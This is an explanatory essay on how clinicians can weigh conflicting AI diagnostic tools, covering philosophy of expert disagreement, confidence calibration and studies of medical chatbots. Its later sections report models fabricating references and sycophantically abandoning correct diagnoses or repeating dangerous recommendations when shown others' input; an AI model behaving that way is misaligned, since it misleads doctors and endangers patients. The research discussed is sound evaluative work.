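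She can also learn more about Tool A instead of the patient. With Tool B at 30%, the combined probability passes 50% only if more than 70% of the growths to which Tool A gives 95% are malignant. Given the 20 cases she has and a uniform prior, the chance of this is about 15%. If the developer or another hospital has outcomes for a few hundred more such cases, there is therefore roughly a 15% chance that a phone call would show she should operate after all. The call poses no risk to the patient, and the answer will be useful for every later patient to whom Tool A gives 95%. A similar call about Tool B would almost certainly not change her decision, because 2,000 of its cases are already on record.

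## What philosophers say about choosing between experts who disagree

A doctor who has both tools' records can work out how much to trust each one. Without the records, she faces a problem that philosophers have studied about human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls it the novice/2-expert problem. Two apparent experts contradict each other, and a novice who can't judge the question herself has to decide which to believe. Goldman asks whether the novice can ever have good reasons for her choice.

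The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that people may believe what others tell them by default, even with no evidence that the speaker is reliable. Goldman points out that this default doesn't help when experts disagree, because nobody can believe both sides, so the layperson needs evidence about the experts themselves. He compares the layperson to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each eyewitness was there and has good eyesight.

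A doctor with two AI readings of a scan is only partly a novice. She may be able to read the scan herself, but she can't follow how either tool reached its figure. A patient who consults two chatbots may be a novice in every respect.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement by other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

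A novice can't check most of the premises in an expert's argument, which Goldman calls "esoteric" statements. But she may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves points unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without being experts. A chatbot can produce a polished rebuttal of almost any point, for either side, in seconds, so its rebuttals are much weaker evidence of expertise. The parts of an argument that a reader can check herself, such as the Geneva totals in Heston and Hwang's study, are still useful, but a tool that prints only a percentage gives her nothing to check.

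Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who share their methods and basic beliefs. The nearest equivalent for a medical AI tool is a mark such as the CE mark, which can't help anyone choose between two tools that both have it.

Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI tool's developer has financial interests, even though the tool itself does not. Both developers presumably want to sell their products, so knowing their interests helps mainly when outsiders have tested one tool and only the developer has tested the other.

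Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that she can use them even if she can't judge the subject herself, because a statement that is esoteric at one time can be easy to check later. Few people can now work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, a biopsy makes a scan result easy to check. A patient who can't read scans can still understand that only 12 of the 20 growths Tool A rated at 95% were malignant.

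Someone could object that applying these criteria well takes expertise the novice lacks. This objection has some force even for track records, because a tool's record may come from larger growths than the patient's or a different make of scanner, and she can't tell whether the difference matters. But she can ask someone who can tell, and that person doesn't need to know which tool is right about her. Goldman also suggests extending trust from proven experts to the people they train. Similarly, a patient might trust a new version of a tool because the old one did well, but this is risky if the update changed how the tool handles cases like hers. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", since novices often can't get the track records at all.

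### When agreement adds nothing

Consulting more experts doesn't help settle a conflict if the additional experts only repeat what another expert believes. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand of them agreeing with him gives us no more reason to believe him than his word alone.

He proves the point with likelihood ratios, and the proof also covers followers who sometimes depart from the source they follow. Suppose one tool reports cancer in 80% of malignant growths and 20% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. When it reports cancer, a second tool also reports cancer 90% of the time, whether or not the growth is malignant. Both tools then report cancer in 72% of malignant growths and 18% of benign ones, so the ratio is still 4. If the second tool repeated only 45% of the first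 tool's false alarms but still repeated 90% of its correct cancer reports, the ratio would be 8.

A second opinion is therefore useful to the extent that it could have exposed a mistake in the first. According to Goldman, a second expert can provide this check either by reaching her view by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or by critically examining the first expert's reasons before agreeing. Two chatbots that learned from much the same text may not reach their answers by separate routes. If a user pastes one chatbot's answer into another and the second agrees, the user can't tell from the agreement alone whether the second chatbot would have rejected a wrong answer.

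John Pollock replied to Goldman that people may treat a factor they know nothing about as irrelevant until they learn otherwise. Novices could then assume that experts' opinions are independent of one another, given the truth of the matter, and side with the majority. Goldman answered that experts in one field are very often influenced by the same people, and that novices can know this. His answer seems at least as strong for AI systems, because a user who doesn't know what data two developers used has no reason to assume the data were different.

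Goldman accepts that agreement among experts can count as evidence even if they are only partly independent of each other, and that a novice may reasonably expect scientists to criticise each other's work. But when experts split more evenly, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other.

### Disagreement between equals

Unlike Goldman's novice, a doctor who has read the scan already has an opinion. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Suppose two equally careful doctors add up the same patient's risk score in their heads, and one gets 9 while the other gets 11.

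On the equal-weight view, each doctor should now think the other's total is as likely to be right as her own. Before they started, each would have agreed that if their totals differed, they were equally likely to have made the mistake. The first doctor's only remaining reason to favour 9 is that it's her answer. On the steadfast view, a doctor who added correctly may stand by her total, because the points add up to 9 and her colleague's mistake doesn't change that.

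Critics of the steadfast view say that nobody can follow it reliably, since the doctor who made the mistake feels just as sure as the one who didn't. Its defenders reply that a standard can be correct even if people can't always tell whether they have met it. The equal-weight view, in contrast, can let people disregard the original evidence. If two doctors misread a scan and put the chance of cancer at 90% and 70%, they could satisfy the view by settling on 80%, even if the scan supports only 10%. Defenders of the equal-weight view can reply that it covers only how to respond to the disagreement and doesn't excuse the misreading.

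A doctor and an AI tool are rarely peers in this sense. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, note that the usual criteria for peers, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply to AI systems. Their evidence differs too, because the tool may have learned from thousands of scans while the doctor has talked to the patient. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, add that peers settle disagreements by exchanging reasons, and a diagnostic tool doesn't respond to reasons. If the doctor could adjust the tool's settings until the result looked sensible, she would only be confirming her own view. Chatbots do respond to arguments, but they may change their answers under pressure even when the argument is bad.

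Tools A and B aren't peers either, since they read the same scan but have very different track records. When one source is known to be more reliable, neither view requires giving both equal weight.

### When a clinician and an AI system disagree

Pozzi and colleagues centre their paper on an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding in the gut comes to hospital suddenly short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in the lungs. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but an experienced clinician would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. Clinical guidelines don't settle which is better. Pozzi and colleagues criticise three general approaches to such conflicts: deferring to the system, overruling it, and getting a second human opinion.

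Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that a doctor who knows a system is better than she is ought to align her verdict with it, although they worry about the effect on patient-centred care. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens reach a milder conclusion about a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree with similar confidence. Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often overstate how well AI performs, and that Dr Parker has information the system lacks. She can see that the patient is stable, and she has heard about the patient's bad experiences with blood thinners. Bjerring and Busch accept that clinical know-how can sometimes excuse a doctor for departing from the system's advice, but they put the burden of proof on her. That seems fair only if the system has done better than doctors who had this kind of information about similar patients.

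Official guidance, such as the World Health Organization's, often supports letting clinicians override AI decisions. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such guidance doesn't explain when to do so, and that overriding a sound system can cause harm. Their example is the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system. Supporters can reply, correctly, that a power to override isn't an instruction to use it, but this leaves the doctor without advice on the case in front of her. Overriding can also create extra work for the clinician. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a thyroid nodule that looks like a benign cyst to the clinician but that an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care, while overriding it means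 documenting and justifying the decision not to do a biopsy.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If the system's output matches the doctor's diagnosis, she may proceed, and if it conflicts, she must consult another physician. They compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with her and dies before the two can discuss it. They argue that she couldn't simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer explain it or take responsibility for it. When one tool's output is just "malignant" and another's is just "benign", one of them will always conflict with her diagnosis, so under this rule she would have to consult a colleague in every such case.

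Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A doctor and a system can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, call this danger "false confirmation". If another physician must also review the cases where doctor and system agree, as Jongsma and Sand think, the AI system saves no time.

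Kempt and Nagel's rule can survive this objection if the doctor's errors and the system's are independent. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, so the rule catches nine out of ten of the doctor's mistakes while sending only 18% of cases to a colleague. If they share errors and are both wrong in 5% of cases, the rule misses half her mistakes. The rule is therefore safer with a system that tends to fail on different cases from the doctor, which a hospital could check from past cases. Pozzi and colleagues also worry that treatment for a lung clot can't wait long and that the second physician might recommend a third option.

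Another, more basic objection to the rule is that a second opinion is just more evidence, like a blood test, so it doesn't matter whether an AI system is a peer. Kempt and Nagel discuss a version of this objection by Matthias Braun and colleagues, and reply that doctors treat second opinions as equal to their own diagnoses. This is a fair description of human second opinions, but Kempt and Nagel themselves treat an AI system's agreement as evidence for a diagnosis, so its disagreement must be evidence against it.

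Pozzi and colleagues would first ask what the disagreement is about. It may be about which evidence to use, if the system has only the scan and Dr Parker has also examined the patient, or about how much weight the evidence deserves, such as how seriously to take the earlier bleeding. It may also be about values, since a full dose of blood thinners is the cautious choice if clots are the main worry, and monitoring is if bleeding is. Missing evidence is a reason to gather more, while a conflict of values is a reason to ask the patient. Dr Parker might also use the system's advice without following it, by giving a short course of blood thinners.

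In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma reject any standard protocol. They complain that "override when necessary" is too vague, but their own advice to consider the context is open to the same objection, and they leave open the question of which disagreements need resolving. They argue that the sources of disagreement vary too much for one rule, and that both sides may be wrong or partly right. But some choices have no middle course, since a surgeon must either operate or not. Distinguishing between types of disagreement does help with Tools A and B. Both use the same scan and give only a probability, so differences over treatment goals don't explain the conflict. The tools differ in how they turn the scan into a probability, and their records are the best guide to which does that better.

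### Opaque but reliable tools

Relying on records means believing a tool without knowing how it works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this. Under their "computational reliabilism", a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four main signs of such a process:

- its results match known solutions and experimental data
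- its results don't depend on quirks of the model
- similar methods have a history of success
- experts in the field endorse it

They doubt that explanations can replace these signs. A second program might produce a heat map that appears to show which parts of a scan influenced the first program's output. But the doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program, which is just as opaque to her.

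However, justified belief isn't enough to justify action. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two doctors can both believe the algorithm and want to keep the baby safe, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) object that a tool can be reliable in one place and time but not in another. They imagine a tool that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of more serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the tool may then overestimate the risk to people from that area. Some of them may have unnecessary surgery, and this will be hard to notice, because removing a tumour that would never have caused harm looks like successful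 treatment. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials can reveal this. They also worry that an opaque treatment recommendation may conceal value judgements, for instance about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life.

In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma answer that their list of signs can be extended, and that different signs justify different degrees of trust. Local monitoring would be an obvious addition, and would deal with much of the factory problem. But because they don't rank the signs, their theory can explain why a doctor may believe Tool B, but not what she should do when two tools each show some of the signs and contradict each other. To decide, she still has to compare how often each tool has been right on cases like this one.

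### What a user has a duty to find out

Ignorance excuses people who couldn't reasonably have known better. *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) gives the example of doctors who misdiagnosed the first Covid-19 patients. They made no mistake, because the knowledge they needed didn't exist yet. But ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who could easily have found out and had good reason to try.

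A doctor doesn't have to understand how a tool works to be responsible for using it. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, which few of them could fully explain. In their reply to critics, they say doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. Jongsma and Sand add a duty to watch for declining accuracy. When two tools conflict, it seems fair for doctors to also ask how many checked cases each tool's accuracy figure is based on and how similar those patients were to their own, which they can do without knowing how either tool works.

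How hard she must look for the answers depends on what they could change. She has no duty to investigate either tool before a biopsy that both outputs support. But if the outputs support opposite decisions about major surgery and she has time to call the developer, she ought to call. In an emergency, she may have to act on what she already knows.

If the developer of Tool A refuses to disclose its record, the developer is responsible for that refusal, and the doctor isn't to blame for not knowing the record. But she knows that she lacks it, so she can't excuse an unnecessary operation by saying that the screen showed 95%. Toro-Tobon argues that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and a duty to investigate every tool during every consultation would make that worse. A hospital can instead ask for the records once, before it buys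 the tools, and put the answers where its doctors will see them.

Even a doctor who does all this will sometimes be wrong. If she has both records, has no further test available, and leaves growths alone because each has a 38% chance of being cancerous, more than a third of them will turn out to be malignant. She will owe those patients an explanation, but the way she decided won't have wronged them.

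## How far AI systems' stated confidence can be trusted

A doctor who can't get a tool's track record can still see the confidence figure on her screen. Its usefulness depends partly on how the system produces it, and every common method can give a wrong answer a high figure.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into fixed categories. It scores each category, then rescales the scores to add up to 100%. These percentages show how well the categories fit compared with each other, but not whether any of them fits. Suppose a classifier trained to tell pneumonia from heart failure on chest X-rays receives an X-ray of a collapsed lung. It still has to divide 100% between pneumonia and heart failure, and it may give almost all of it to one of them.

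A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. If the answer is a letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence figure. In free text, this can understate confidence because the model may split its probability between synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, note that outsiders often can't see token probabilities in commercial models, and that training on human feedback can distort them. In tests with medical images, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that a measure based on the probability of the answer's label was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but among the worst calibrated on several models. A hospital could use such a measure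 to decide which answers to withhold, but doctors shouldn't read it as the probability that an answer is right.

The confidence a chatbot states as a number depends on when it is asked and whose answer it is rating. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that models' figures were usually better when they gave them after answering than before. On mathematics problems, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from chance level (0.50) to 0.79. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models expressed up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A chatbot that compares its own answer with another system's may therefore favour its own.

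Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back. This exposes answers that the model reaches by chance, but not mistakes that it makes every time. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 "decision models", a new type of model that returns a probability for each option on a fixed list without writing any text. One of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, gave the same answers to 1,271 questions in all three runs, and 137 of those answers were wrong.

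None of these methods reliably detects a case unlike the ones the system learned from. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem by giving nine model set-ups 18 case descriptions with lists of possible diagnoses that left out the right one. Six of the nine gave at least one wrong diagnosis a probability of 90% or more. When the researchers added "none of the above" to the lists, GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, never chose it. Models do better when a question is obviously unanswerable. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked about things like the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, models usually stated about 25% confidence, which is the chance of guessing correctly among four options.

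### Confidence on medical questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia et al., *JMIR Medical Informatics*, 2025) found that models' stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers. It tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several smaller open models, on 655 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in five specialties. Each question appeared in its original wording and two paraphrases, for a total of 1,965. On average, the models stated 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o had the widest gap, at 5.4 points. Qwen2-7B, which was right only 46% of the time, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

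The best models have improved a great deal since then. Madrid-García and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol to give a probability for every option on 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish exams. It answered 171 correctly, including all 170 to which it gave at least 90%. Those questions were too easy to reveal much about its confidence, but they also tested it on 52 harder case descriptions, each with a list of 5 to 18 possible diagnoses that included the correct one. GPT-6 Sol got 40 of these right, including all 23 to which it gave at least 90%. Its average confidence was 81%, close to its accuracy of 77%. However, 23 correct answers out of 23 are compatible with a true accuracy on such answers as low as about 86%, and most of the descriptions came from published case reports that the model may have seen in training.

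Stated confidence from other recent models is much less informative. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked three cheaper models to diagnose 78 skin problems from patients' photographs and to rate their confidence from one to five. The ratings hardly varied and had little relation to how difficult the case was. When the rating was five, one model agreed with dermatologists 67% of the time and another 47%. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, though, and the dermatologists often disagreed among themselves.

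Some models are underconfident. On a small diagnostic test in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly with an average confidence of only 79%. A user who always sided with the more confident system would have rejected it in favour of any overconfident rival. More accurate models don't always give more useful confidence figures. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, but its confidence had a lower AUROC (0.79 against 0.87). Both made so few mistakes that this difference may be due to chance.

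ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models on 200 general questions that they kept private, so that no model could have learned the answers. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was newer than several models that beat it. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it can't show on its own which of the two a model lacks.

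### Why two systems' figures are not on one scale

Freyer and colleagues tested decision models on the same 1,273 questions, written in the style of US medical licensing exams. Jev assigned a probability of at least 90% to 877 of its answers, and Solar Decide to 1,017. Both averaged about 98% confidence on these answers, but Jev was right 98.3% of the time and Solar Decide 89.2%. So despite similar average confidence, the odds that a high-confidence answer was right were about 57 to 1 for Jev and 8 to 1 for Solar Decide.

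| System | Task | Answers at 90% or more | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | US exam questions | 877 | 98.3% |
| Solar Decide | US exam questions | 1,017 | 89.2% |
| Solar Decide Flash | US exam questions | 752 | 87.2% |
| Jev | Rheumatology exam (English) | 132 | 98.5% |
| Jev | Rheumatology cases | 13 | 84.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Rheumatology cases | 22 | 95.5% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Rheumatology cases | 15 | 73.3% |
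| GPT-6 Sol | Rheumatology cases | 23 | 100% |

The rheumatology results come from Madrid-García and colleagues. On the case descriptions, when the systems stated confidence of 90% or more, Microsoft-Decision-1 was right about 73% of the time and GPT-6 Sol was right 100% of the time. These rates are imprecise because they come from so few answers, but the difference is too large to ignore. If the two systems had disagreed about a diagnosis with equal confidence, GPT-6 Sol's answer would have been the better one to trust.

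A system can also be underconfident on one task and overconfident on another. GPT-6 Luna's confidence averaged 91% on the English exam questions, where its accuracy was 98%, and 70% on the case descriptions, where its accuracy was 63%. Raising its stated confidence to correct for the exam results would have made it more overconfident on the cases.

A model that is less accurate overall can be more reliable when it states high confidence. Kev 4B was the least accurate of Freyer and colleagues' 13 decision models, at 68%, but it gave a confidence of 90% or more to only 199 answers, and six of those were wrong. Its high-confidence answers were more likely to be right than those of Solar Decide, which was more accurate overall. If a tool has been shown to discriminate well, a doctor can reasonably assume that its "95%" is a stronger answer than its own "70%", but not that it is stronger than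 another tool's "70%".

### Recalibration on local cases

A hospital can put two tools on the same scale by recalibrating both, which means adjusting their figures to match outcomes among its own patients. One way is to group past cases by the tool's figure and use the observed rate in each group, as in the example of Tool A. This takes many cases at every figure. A method that needs fewer cases fits a single formula to all the figures at once:

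log-odds of corrected figure = *a* + *b* × log-odds of stated figure

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Changing *a* raises or lowers all the figures, and a *b* between 0 and 1 makes extreme figures more moderate. For example, if *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, the corrected odds are the square root of the stated odds. A stated 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A stated 99% becomes 91%, and 50% stays the same.

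As long as *b* is positive, the formula keeps the cases in the same order, so it can correct calibration but can't improve discrimination. If a model's confidence is nearly the same for right and wrong answers, as in the 2025 benchmark, recalibration will move every confidence figure close to the model's overall accuracy, which would at least correct its overconfidence.

To recalibrate a tool, the hospital needs past cases with both the tool's figure and a reliable diagnosis. The tool's figure must not affect which patients get that diagnosis. If doctors biopsy only the growths that a tool rates above 50%, the hospital can't find out how many of those rated at 20% were malignant. Recalibrating a chatbot may require an expert to mark each answer, which takes much longer than looking up a biopsy result.

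The main obstacle to checking an AI system's stated confidence is often having too few cases. If 80 of 100 answers given with the same stated confidence were right, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. With 25 answers, it is about 16. The suggested minimum for a full calibration curve is 200 patients with the condition and 200 without, so a clinic where one in ten patients has the condition would need to collect data on about 2,000. Madrid-García and colleagues had only 13 high-confidence answers from Jev on the rheumatology cases, of which 11 were right, so the true rate could be anywhere from 58% to 96%.

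The hospital should also set some cases aside to test the corrected figures. It has to repeat the exercise when the tool changes, and Madrid-García and colleagues warn that providers may change models without notice. They recommend choosing confidence thresholds separately for each model and task, much as Omar and colleagues had called for separate calibration curves for each model and specialty. But recalibration does not help with a patient who is unlike anyone in the hospital's past cases.

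### Whether cited sources exist and support the claim

If a chatbot gives sources, a reader can check them instead of relying on its confidence. The first check is whether the sources exist. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders asked ChatGPT-5 about 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines and collected 2,736 references. About 7% of the references were fabricated, and only 49% were correct in every detail. Many of the errors were minor, and the most common was a wrong identification number in the PubMed database. But only 8% of the responses had no errors in any reference.

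*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found a far higher rate of fabrication in intensive care for brain injuries and other neurological emergencies, where 27% of the references from GPT and 50% of those from Grok were fabricated. Many of the fabricated references had plausible authors, real journal titles and believable page numbers, so a reader could detect them only by searching for them. Rates may be lower in newer models and in fields with more literature, but even the 7% in orthopaedics is high enough that a doctor should look up any reference that a decision depends on.

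Systems that retrieve documents before quoting them can largely avoid inventing sources. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a research prototype of this kind, in which 601 of 621 quotes matched their source exactly or closely. But real quotes don't guarantee that a claim is supported. An evaluator checked 50 of the prototype's claims and found that 43 followed directly from individual quotes. Most of the others combined sources. For example, the prototype based its claim that stabilising the disease with the drug Xeloda "is crucial for managing pancreatic cancer" on a Reddit post about needing treatment and an article about how aggressive the cancer is.

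An AI answer with more citations isn't necessarily better supported. *Med-V1* (2026) found that GPT-5 produced far more citations than GPT-4o, but that both made fewer supported claims than human experts. It also identified 32 statements in expert-written clinical guidelines that contradicted the article they cited.

Doctors' impressions of how well an answer is sourced are a poor substitute for checking the sources. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians. OpenEvidence had its biggest lead on source quality, where its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 39 percentage points. But the physicians in this main analysis saw the answers without their citations, so they were rating how well sourced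 the answers seemed. Results were similar among physicians who did see the citations. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, which may also have favoured it.

A stricter test is whether a system can reach the same conclusions as experts who have reviewed all the evidence. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research. The AI agents could search the web for studies but couldn't access the reviews. Each conclusion received a score from 0 to 1, which combined the share of its statements that the review supported with the share of the review's conclusions that it covered. The best agent scored 0.337. Consumer tools, including OpenEvidence and Google AI Overview, scored between 0.361 and 0.522 even though they could find the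 reviews, and they sometimes contradicted the reviews. The scoring is harsh, since a true statement that doesn't appear in the review counts against the answer, but contradicting the review is harder to excuse.

### Whether models convey the quality of evidence

A source can exist and support a claim but still be weak evidence. Medical reviewers often rate certainty with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025) explains that evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies starts lower. A case series, which describes a group of patients with no comparison group, therefore starts below a randomised trial. Reviewers can then lower the rating for any of five reasons, which *Can Resistance Training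 Prevent Breast Cancer-Related Lymphedema?* lists:

- risk of bias, for instance if patients knew which treatment they had
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, such as studying different patients from those in question
- imprecision, usually because there were too few patients
- publication bias, when studies with disappointing results go unpublished

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight (downloadable) models to grade clinical claims on a similar four-level scale. Among the models that gave usable grades, the median accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A simple statistical model that used the language models' internal activations reached 47%, but it relied largely on the wording of the claims and didn't generalize to new topics. The language models saw only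 short claims, with no study to appraise, and none was among the most capable available. The result is a reason to distrust grades that models give from memory, but not to assume that a frontier model would fail if given the full trial report.

Models seem better at recognising the type of study than at judging how well researchers carried it out. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best with humans on study design and type of data, and less well on sampling, validity and analysis. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* found that models' overall risk-of-bias judgements matched those in Cochrane reviews for 57.5% of trials when the question was about being assigned to a treatment, and 70% when it was about sticking to it. A chatbot may therefore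 correctly say that a claim comes from a randomised trial, but miss the flaws that would lower its GRADE rating.

Models can also drop the uncertainty in a source. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that when models rewrote clinical text, their main error with uncertainty was to remove it, for example by turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". The rewritten text stayed fluent and factually plausible, so nothing in it would alert a reader. If a conflict between two answers depends on the quality of the evidence, the reader should look for a GRADE rating in the review or guideline itself.

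### What happens when a model sees someone else's answer

A user with two conflicting answers might show one chatbot the other's answer and ask which is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to other people's reasoning. It used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, which differed in how much they reasoned before answering. Each version first listed possible diagnoses on its own. In separate tests, it also saw a clinician's list and recommended next steps, with instructions to do its own analysis.

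When the clinician was an expert whose list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 versions improved. Some of this gain was copying. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and 14 of the 21 got significantly worse. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. On average, the models also repeated 32% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once in 20 runs. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5%.

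Lopez and colleagues also tested whether models would switch diagnoses when a clinician argued against their first choice. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician was right, it switched to the correct diagnosis every time. But when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it still switched 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 100/97, or about 1.03, so a switch by GPT-4o is almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched in about 27% of cases when the clinician was right and 6% to 7% when the clinician was wrong, a ratio of about 4. A switch by GPT-5 was therefore stronger evidence, but it also failed to switch in nearly three quarters of the cases where the clinician was right.

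These experiments used clinicians' reasoning, and another AI system's answer may have a stronger or weaker effect. But a second model's opinion is no longer independent once it has seen the first one's answer. It is therefore safer to ask each model separately, in a new conversation, and save both answers before comparing them. Lopez and colleagues suggest that clinicians get the model's own list of diagnoses before sharing theirs, at least with models that are easily swayed. If a model must see someone else's view, it helps to present that view as doubtful. When the researchers had the clinician say "I am not confident in my reasoning", the three models tested recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to bad input and kept the benefit of good input.

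## Experiments on confident and cautious human advisers

Psychologists have used coins, fictional advisers and invented witnesses to study how people choose between confident and cautious sources. Their experiments suggest why a doctor might give Tool A's 95% too much weight, and what would lead her to discount it.

### Strength and weight

In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) describes experiments he ran with Dale Griffin, which they published in 1992. Griffin and Tversky distinguish the strength of evidence, or how extreme it is, from its weight, which includes both its amount and its credibility. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and weight is how credible the writer is. They argue that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

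In one experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw the results of 12 series of spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student whose answers came closest won $20.

The correct calculation starts from even odds. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A head and a tail therefore cancel out, so the answer depends only on how many more heads there are than tails. Three extra heads give odds of 1.5³, or 3.4, which is a probability of 77%, whether they come from three spins or 17.

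| Heads and tails | Share of heads | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 0 | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| 4 and 1 | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| 6 and 3 | 67% | 77% | 66.9% |
| 10 and 7 | 59% | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 and 0 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 and 2 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 and 6 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

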